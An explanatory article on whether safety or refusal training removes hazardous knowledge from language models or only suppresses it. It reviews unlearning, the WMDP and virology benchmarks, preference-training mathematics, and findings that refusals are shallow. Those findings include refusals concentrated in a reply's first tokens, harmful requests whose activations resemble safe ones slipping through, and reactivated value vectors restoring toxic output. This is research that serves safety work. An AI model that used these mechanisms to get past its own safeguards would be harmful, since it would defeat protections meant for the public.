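# Does hazardous knowledge survive safety training in language models, and what does that mean for refusals?

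## What is the difference between a model that will not answer and one that does not know?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large collection of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Some of the text they learn from covers dangerous subjects, such as pathogens and cyberattacks, so developers later train them to decline certain requests. A user who sees a refusal cannot tell from it whether the model still has the information.

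Suppose two models, A and B, are asked what year the World Health Organization was founded, and both reply that they cannot help with that. Model A's training text included the date, 1948, many thousands of times, and its developer later trained it to decline questions about international bodies. Model B was trained to decline the same questions, but its developer had removed every trace of the date from its training text beforehand. Nobody could tell the models apart from these replies. Yet rewording the question might get A to answer 1948, whereas B could give that answer only by a lucky guess.

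### From text to weights

Both models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units, loosely resembling neurons, with connections from each layer to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. Training sets a large model's billions of weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next.

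Activations, by contrast, are temporary. The program turns the words of a question into numbers and passes them through the layers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights. The intermediate results are the activations, and a different question produces different activations from the same weights. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

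The weights get most of their content in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For each passage in an enormous quantity of text, an algorithm checks how much probability the network gave to the actual next word, then shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the network gives "1948" a 1% chance after "The WHO dates from", the error is about 4.6; at 90%, it is about 0.1.

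A model's weights store associations, which are regularities learned from text that make some continuations more probable than others after a given context. To say that a model "knows" the date is shorthand for an association of this sort. The network has no separate record for the WHO. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe knowledge as spread over many weights, with individual facts so entangled that editing one can damage unrelated ones. For the same reason, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against treating a model like a database, because no one can look up the entry for a single fact and delete it.

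Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and it makes the same kind of small changes to the same weights as the original training. Refusal training is fine-tuning that favours declining certain kinds of request, so that "I can't help with that" becomes the most likely response to them. This changes the weights, but it does not necessarily change the knowledge stored in them. A change that makes a refusal more probable after a direct question could leave "1948" as probable as before in the middle of an encyclopedia article.

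### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes information harder to get out of a model but leaves it in the weights. Removal takes it out of the weights. Model A is a case of suppression. Model B never had the date, so there was nothing to remove, but it shows what a successful removal would produce. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the idea of removal strict by asking whether the weights would be predictably different if the true answer had been 1949.

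Researchers define removal in different ways. Bogen and colleagues use it to mean taking particular items out of the training data, usually by training a new model without them. But a developer could delete one encyclopedia article on request, retrain from scratch at great expense, and still get a model that completes the sentence with 1948, because the date appears in thousands of documents. For safety purposes, a developer needs to remove the fact, whichever document it came from, so the definition based on what the weights contain is more useful.

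Unlearning means training a finished model with the aim of removing chosen knowledge. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or only suppress it. It classes training a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression. If Model A were trained this way, it would print "I don't know" while its weights still held the date, so that answer is no better evidence of missing knowledge than a refusal is. The survey also reviews findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge behave like suppression.

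### Three places where a change can occur

Something can change in what the model says, in what it represents while it processes a request, or in what its weights store.

Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks any reply containing "1948". The filter changes only what reaches the user. The network's computation stays the same, and a researcher with access to the activations might well find the date in them.

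Other methods disturb the activations so that the network no longer forms a usable representation of the date when the subject comes up. Some do this without changing the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, groups these with methods that act on the input or the output, and notes that all of them may suppress what an observer sees while leaving the underlying representation intact. Others fine-tune the weights to produce the disturbance. In both cases the association may survive in the weights, and a different input may retrieve it. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. As Deeb and Roger point out, a probe can fail to find information that the weights still hold.

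Removing knowledge from a model requires changing its weights, because that is where training put the knowledge. But most changes to weights don't remove knowledge. Shankar and colleagues propose three levels of effect: behavioural suppression, attenuation of the model's representations, and true forgetting, which means that the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the material. These levels correspond fairly well to outputs, activations and weights, but they describe how deep an effect goes, not where the change was made. Refusal training, for example, changes the weights but may affect only behaviour.

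### Facts, tasks and the WMDP benchmark

Hazardous information, meaning information that could materially help someone cause serious harm, is often more complicated than a date. Carrying out a task requires putting facts in the right order and noticing when a step has gone wrong. A model may have the facts without that ability, just as a person can recite a soufflé recipe and still bake a flat one. Much of the information is also dual-use, with legitimate purposes alongside the harmful ones, so a developer cannot simply aim to remove all of it.

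The public benchmark that recurs in research on this subject, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), mostly measures what a model knows rather than whether it will answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI brought together the academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions. They cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's project announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*. Over half of those concerned cybersecurity and only about a tenth chemistry.

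A public test of the most dangerous details would itself help attackers, so Li and colleagues built a proxy, with questions about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind. Outside researchers had little else to work with, because AI companies and governments kept their own tests private and those tests covered a narrow range of scenarios.

By analogy, a bakery could check whether a model has learned the secret recipe for its rye loaf without printing the recipe in the test. It could ask about developing new sourdoughs (a precursor), a similar loaf in a published cookbook (a neighbour), or keeping a starter alive (a component). A model that fails all of these probably cannot recite the recipe. The WMDP team also dropped every question its experts flagged as sensitive and checked the question set against United States export controls.

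Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Yi-34B, one of the stronger freely downloadable models of the time, correctly answered 75.3% of the biology questions and 49.7% of the cybersecurity questions before unlearning.

Li and colleagues argue that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a high score does not show a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Their caution about high scores seems right. The inference from low scores is safer for an unaltered model than for one that has been through safety training or unlearning, because the altered model may still have the knowledge but decline to give it. Li and colleagues raise this possibility and used probes to check for it, though probes have their own weakness.

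WMDP also mostly leaves out defensive knowledge, such as safety protocols, because its creators did not want to encourage anyone to delete it, and it omits some areas of biology that they thought unsuitable to list publicly. Deeb and Roger found that it is not a clean test of facts, because it includes questions that test skill and some questions depend on the same pieces of information. Most importantly, a multiple-choice score does not measure whether a person with the model would get further in practice than a person without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" of this kind, in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

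### Open and closed weights

How much the difference between Model A and Model B matters depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send text in and get text back. The developer can screen requests and replies with separate classifiers, watch for abuse, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledges in its post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that refusal training and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but do not change the knowledge stored in the model.

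An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most releases, though often called open source, leave out the training data and the rest of the training pipeline. They also stress that release is irreversible. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall the copies afterwards. Downloaded copies run without the developer's screening and monitoring. They keep the effects of refusal training, which are stored in the weights, but Tse and colleagues note that even well-meant fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken them.

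This helps settle a disagreement about how much protection is enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may suffice for harmful knowledge, and that laws on deleting personal data are the more likely reason to demand removal. Shankar and colleagues count hazardous knowledge among the cases where only true forgetting is a meaningful defence, because attackers may have full access to the weights. If only the developer has the weights, suppression in Model A can protect the date for as long as the developer's other safeguards hold. Once a stranger has downloaded Model A, the date is on the stranger's computer, even if the model refuses to give it. Someone who downloaded Model B would have to find the date elsewhere. The WHO's founding date is easy to find in a library, but some hazardous information could be much harder to find.

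## How does ordinary training text give a model associations with dangerous topics?

Model A learned the WHO's founding date from documents in its training text. Hazardous information gets into a model's weights the same way, usually without anyone intending it.

### The next-token loss

The negative logarithm that measures a model's error in pretraining is called the loss. Where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token (a word or fragment of a word),

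loss = −ln *p*

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter". If the model gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

The correction gets smaller as the prediction improves. A network gives every possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The upward push on the correct token's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is that token's probability, so the push falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in this example. The training algorithm works backwards from that push through the layers to estimate how much each weight contributed to the error and how far to move it.

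Pretraining lowers the model's average loss over all the training text. The loss formula doesn't take into account what a sentence is about, whether it is true, or what a reader could do with it. The same arithmetic raises the probability of "Jupiter" in a sentence about planets and of the next word in a virology paper.

### How facts accumulate

A model retains little of a fact it sees only once. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this with OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and partly trained versions. They resumed pretraining from those versions and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, that the model could not have seen before. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each time the model saw a passage,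 the probability it gave the key phrase jumped, then fell as it trained on other text. Repetition raised the probability further because each new gain came before the last had faded.

The fading slowed with time. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between encounters beyond which the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They extrapolated the threshold from fitted curves and expect it to differ between facts, partly because related facts may support one another. Their model with 7 billion weights gained more from each encounter than the one with 1 billion, though both are small by current standards.

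Wording also matters. The model improved more immediately after seeing passages repeated word for word than after seeing paraphrases, but it also forgot the repeated passages faster, and the two groups ended at a similar level. With paraphrases, the model became almost as good at completing a reworded sentence as at completing the original. Chang and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found that a model needs to see knowledge in varied forms before people can reliably extract it. A subject easily meets that condition when textbooks, journals and newspapers each describe it in their own words.

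It also matters which words appear together. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For the WHO question, these documents would contain both the organisation's name and 1948. Accuracy rose with the count in models of up to 176 billion weights, and the team found evidence that the relationship was causal. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

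That 2022 estimate now looks too pessimistic about what models would be able to do. The World-Class Biology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, requires written answers about niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it before its limited release in June 2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Some of that score probably comes from reasoning, since the questions also involve interpreting experiments, and a model can sometimes work out an answer that isn't in any document. So the result does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol memorised rare documents, but a developer can no longer assume that a model will fail to answer a question because few people know the answer.

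### Where the weights hold facts

Current language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward layers work as a memory. In simplified form, such a layer computes

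FF(*x*) = *f*(*x*·*K*ᵀ)·*V*

where *x* is the incoming activations and *K* and *V* are tables of weights. Each row of *K*, a key, responds to some pattern in the text. The function *f* typically keeps the positive matches and sets the rest to zero. Each key has a partner in *V*, a value, which favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. One key might respond to sentences about when an organisation began, for example, and its value would then make years more probable.

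A single table of numbers can store many overlapping associations. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes one such table, using a construction from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues. Each token is represented by a vector, which is a list of numbers. For every pair of tokens, the construction multiplies the two vectors to make a grid of numbers, then scales the grid by the logarithm of the probability that one token follows the other. The table is the sum of these grids. Because the vectors of different tokens are almost perpendicular, feeding in "solar" brings out the tokens likely to follow it and very little else. Every number in the table is a sum over all the pairs, so no single number belongs to one association. Real models are messier than this construction, but it makes the entanglement that Shankar and colleagues describe easier to picture.

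Feed-forward layers are a large part of a model, about two-thirds of a typical code-writing one according to *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024), but they are probably not the only place where associations are stored. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) analyzes linear layers in general, the tables of weights that transformers also use in attention. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes a linear layer by adding a small product of the layer's input and an error signal for each training example. The trained layer therefore equals its starting weights plus the sum of those products, and its response to a new input depends on how closely that input resembles the training inputs. In this sense every training passage leaves a contribution in the weights, though most are far too small to find.

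*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that a model's built-in key-value memories are nearly as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations into recognisable features. But knowing roughly what a value vector stands for is still far from being able to list everything a model has stored about a subject.

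### Why the text includes dangerous subjects

Most writing about dangerous subjects exists for good reasons. Microbiology textbooks explain how pathogens cause disease because doctors need to know. Journals publish laboratory methods so that other scientists can repeat the work. Newspapers cover outbreaks and hacking, and software companies describe the flaws they fix so that customers will install the update. A training set broad enough to make a model useful to a nurse or a network administrator will contain much of this writing.

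Developers also want the scientific text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, specially curated to preserve high-value science, mathematics and code. The company filtered out duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data. It planned detection aimed at individual harms for future models. Even a developer that looks for hazardous documents has to decide which virology is hazardous, then apply that decision to more text than people could read.

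### Scores on biology tests

Recent models do very well on tests of dual-use biology. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio created with the Center for AI Safety. Each of its 322 questions describes a practical laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Blind guessing therefore succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten, compared with 25% on WMDP. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential and left out overtly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the answers are meant to be impossible to find on the internet. Expert virologists with web access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

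*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on matched questions. Justen (2025) tested 27 models in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* and found that the top score on the text-only questions had more than quadrupled since November 2022. Progress since then has been slower but steady. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than any expert who had taken the test, and about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that SecureBio had measured 57.8% for that model on the questions it did not refuse, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

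Open-weight models score nearly as well. Reflection AI ran Beam and 12 others on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying. Scores ranged from 48.3% to Beam's 61%, all above the 31% that is enough to beat the median expert. On World-Class Biology, where PhD-level biologists averaged below 14%, Beam scored 37.9%.

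Experts still outperform models on some tests. On ProtocolQA, where test-takers write corrections to faulty laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54%.

Refusals make all of these scores hard to interpret. Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up through practice. That score counts refusals as wrong answers, and Astra refused so often that counting them all as correct raises it to 90%. The score alone doesn't show how many of the refused questions Astra could have answered.

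### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help beginners with practical work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory, through 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

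The five tasks together modelled a workflow for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They ranged from accurate pipetting to producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off. They initially included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was added partway through.

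Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, at 69% against 55%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that using a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

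The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues suggest that o3's virology score didn't carry over to laboratory work partly because experts write test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

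These models date from mid-2025, more than a year ago, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups who intended harm. That judgment is about capable teams, so it can be right even if novices still gain little.

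## What does refusal training change, and what does it leave in place?

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it receives, so it may well answer a question on any subject. Refusal training changes this, usually in two stages. The model first learns from written examples of refusals, then from comparisons between its own replies.

### Learning from examples

The first part of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning. People write refusals for requests the model should decline, and they include answers to ordinary requests so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. For Model A, one training example might pair "What year was the WHO founded?" with "I can't help with that."

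The training algorithm then raises the probability of each token in the written refusal, just as it did with ordinary text in pretraining. The date 1948 isn't in the example. It becomes a less likely reply only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 100%, so making the refusal more likely leaves less probability for the others.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to train on such judgments, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many of these choices, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts them. The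 usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

P(reply 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Equal scores represent people who prefer the refusal 50% of the time, and a gap of 6 in favour of the refusal represents people who prefer it 99.75% of the time.

In the last step the model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out what would happen if the score were all that counted. The best strategy would be to put all the probability on the single top-scoring reply, and the model would lose its fluency and variety. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, meaning the version that existed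 before reward training. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the new probabilities differ from the original ones, and is zero if they are identical. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given difference.

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The adjustment is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

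### The ideal result of reward training

The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 100%. Physicists have long used the same expression to describe how particles spread over energy levels. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a belief update, with the original model's probabilities as the starting beliefs and the reward as new evidence.

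Suppose that before reward training, Model A answers the WHO question with "1948" 60% of the time, answers "1946" (the year governments signed the organisation's constitution) 30% of the time, and refuses 10% of the time. Let β be 1, and let the reward be 6 for refusing and 0 for either date. The multiplier is then exp(6), or about 403, for a refusal and exp(0), or 1, for either date.

| Reply | Original probability | After multiplying | New probability |
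|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 60% | 0.60 | 1.5% |
| 1946 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Refusal | 10% | 40.3 | 97.8% |

The model now refuses about 98% of the time, but 1948 is still twice as likely as 1946. 1948 appears in two-thirds of the rare replies that contain a date, the same share as before training.

The penalty explains why refusals stop short of 100%. A model that always refused would get the full reward of 6 minus a penalty of 2.30, for a total of 3.70, slightly less than the 3.72 for the mixture in the table. If β were 2, the penalty for any given departure would double, and the ideal model would refuse only 69% of the time.

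The two dates keep their ratio because they earn the same reward. If the reward model scored 1946 one point higher than 1948, the wrong date would become more likely than the right one. That could happen if the people comparing replies objected to an accurate hazardous answer more than to a muddled one. Under the formula, then, refusal training preserves the order of the answers when their rewards are equal, but can change it when they differ.

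All of this describes an ideal set of output probabilities rather than any real model's weights. Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent the ideal, and that a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Two networks could also give the same replies but store quite different things, like Models A and B. Researchers had to look inside models before and after training to find out what it does to the weights.

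### Wrappers

Some of the earliest evidence came from small transformers trained to count letters. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained models mostly to count the *a*s in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the *b*s instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s as before and adding one.

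The model did roughly that. When the team removed 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned network, it went back to counting *a*. A probe could also still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that has hardly changed. Wrappers were common, but fine-tuning did change the underlying computation when the training steps were larger and the data contained no shortcut.

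Jain and colleagues then studied models that write short children's stories. These models had learned to include a plot twist on request and were fine-tuned to leave twists out. To test whether the ability was gone, the team trained them to write twists again and gave the same training to a comparison model whose pretraining had contained no stories with twists. The comparison model corresponds to Model B.

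Only two of the six fine-tuning runs had reduced twists to the comparison model's starting level of 12% of stories, so those two are the fairest test. After 30 steps of retraining, they produced twists in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the comparison model. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. The comparison model caught up by 3,000 steps.

Nearly all the published percentages are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests small samples, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the loss showed the same pattern. Within 30 to 300 steps, it fell lower in the fine-tuned models than it ever did in the comparison models. This advantage is hard to explain unless much of the ability had survived.

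### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference training to reduce toxic language in a real but old and small language model, the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe on more than half a million online comments to detect toxic text, then searched the model's feed-forward layers for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors favoured insults or swear words.

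The team then made 24,576 pairs of continuations, each with one toxic and one nontoxic, and trained the model with DPO until it stopped improving, which took about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Lee and colleagues found that training barely changed the weights. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. That figure alone is weak evidence that the ability survived, because the same tiny changes were enough to halve the toxicity.

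The toxic values provide better evidence. They were almost unchanged after training, but their keys activated much less. Small changes throughout the earlier layers had together shifted the activations, so they tended to miss the patterns that trigger those keys. Lee and colleagues conclude that training had bypassed the ability without removing it, and they confirmed this by reactivating a few of the vectors, which brought the toxicity score back to 0.458.

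The wrappers in the counting models were confined to a few neurons, whereas GPT-2's changes were spread thinly over many layers. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty accounts for the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually include one. The penalty applies to the model's probabilities and limits the weights only indirectly, so it can't fully explain why the weights moved so little.

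### Separating safe requests from unsafe ones

GPT-2 learned to avoid a style of language everywhere. A chatbot has the harder task of declining some requests while answering others that use many of the same words. For example, it should decline to design a weapon, but it can help design a bicycle and can usually answer questions about a weapon's history.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language in which each request combined a task with something to perform it on, and only the combination determined whether the request counted as unsafe. They trained small transformers to carry out the safe requests and to answer the unsafe ones with a single "null" token, which stood for a refusal. They compared three training methods: supervised examples, DPO and a form of unlearning. Where they could, they repeated the analysis on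 two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, by comparing the pretrained and chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

All three methods separated the activations for safe and unsafe requests into clusters. The feed-forward weights changed very little, but the changes steered unsafe requests towards the null space of a table of weights, which is the set of inputs that the table turns into zero. The layer therefore passed on much less of its usual output for unsafe requests and treated safe ones much as before.

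This change is more selective than the one in GPT-2, but it has a similar weakness. The protection depends on a request's activations falling in the cluster for unsafe requests. Jain and colleagues found that when a harmful request's activations resembled those of safe ones, the model processed it like a safe request, and it still had the ability to carry it out.

### The first few words of a reply

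Refusal training also affects some parts of a reply more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The team then tested the pretrained versions, which had never had refusal training. These gave harmful replies to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the team started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models to continue a refusal, so refusal training only had to get them to start one.

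Qi and colleagues also took complete harmful answers and measured how much the chat model's probabilities differed from the pretrained model's at each token. The difference, measured as KL divergence, was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. If Model A followed the same pattern, it would be far more likely to start a reply with "I can't" than with "The WHO". But if a reply did begin "The WHO dates from", the next word would be "1948" about as often as before refusal training.

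This is partly because the algorithm, as in pretraining, pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a 10% chance, the push is 0.9. Once the reply reads "I can't help", the model may already give "with" a 95% chance, so the push is only 0.05. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the reply.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this reasoning into a theorem that covers both supervised training and DPO. The theorem assumes that a pretrained model becomes almost certain of each next token once a reply is under way. When they checked this with 256 harmful instructions, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but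 well short of certainty, so the theorem is better taken as describing a tendency.

Qi and colleagues give two further reasons. People who write training examples rarely produce a reply that starts to comply and then refuses, because people don't talk that way. Reward training scores the model on its own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes replies that start to comply, so there are almost none to penalise.

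### Training deeper refusals

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by training a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This made the model's probabilities keep differing from the pretrained model's further into a harmful reply, and often made the model more robust.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models with this deeper training on replies that already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. The models refused about 40% of the time on average. A deeper-trained version of Gemma 2 9B refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of questions, while the ordinary version never did so more than 1.3% of the time. The training helps a good deal, but its effect fades as the reply gets longer.

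Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell from a model's activations whether its reply was harmful. Using activations at certain formatting tokens, the classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time. The activations therefore contained a usable signal of harm while the models kept writing. The team's defence checks for that signal during the reply and stops the reply if it is harmful, without changing the weights.

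Newer proposals try to control more carefully where in a reply the model refuses. Lyu and colleagues train a model to return to a refusal at any point in a reply once it has started writing harmful text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment and then a decision about whether to answer. Its probabilities differ from the untrained model's throughout the assessment, and most of all around the decision. They gradually converge afterward.

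"Deeper" in this research means later in the reply, not further into what the model knows. In *ShallowDefend*'s design, the convergence after the decision suggests that training leaves the answers themselves largely unchanged.

### Models that reason before they reply

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they reply, so the first words a user sees are no longer the first words the model produces. Developers can use the chain of thought for refusal training. OpenAI trained its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with a method called deliberative alignment. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes the method as having two stages. First, supervised examples teach the model to recall the developer's safety rules and reason about them. Then the model goes through reward training, in which another model judges whether its replies are safe.

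Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They gave 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, to GPT-OSS-20B and three other open reasoning models. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain. If the prompt alone determined whether the model would refuse, replies that shared a chain would agree no more often than replies from different chains.

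In all four models, replies that shared a chain of thought agreed more than replies with different chains. The effect was strongest for a subset of prompts on which one chain led to a refusal every time and another led to an answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the chain was complete. On a scale from 0 to 1, the compliance scores of replies with the same chain had an average standard deviation of 0.003.

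The team looked more closely at 32 of the most variable prompts for each of two models. In one, an 8-billion-weight Llama that had learned by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually. The Llama model had no documented safety training of its own, so the difference may come from how the two models learned to refuse, but two models are too few to be sure.

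In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), some models' activations point towards a refusal during the reasoning, but this signal drops sharply just before the reply. The drop came from a small set of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Switching off those heads increased refusals. The researchers also improved safety with less training by choosing the examples where the signal dropped most.

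A reasoning model can refuse after a long chain of thought and still have the answer. For example, it could write 1948 in its private reasoning, consult a rule about international bodies, and then decline to give the date.

### From toxicity to hazardous facts

These results may not fully apply to hazardous facts in a large modern model, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and toxicity is a poor match for a fact about a pathogen. A single word can make a sentence toxic, and such words are common online, whereas a hazardous fact may appear in only a few documents. Chang and colleagues found that models gradually lose newly learned facts while they train on other text, so some rarely seen facts might fade during refusal training even though it doesn't target them. Common facts are much less vulnerable to this loss.

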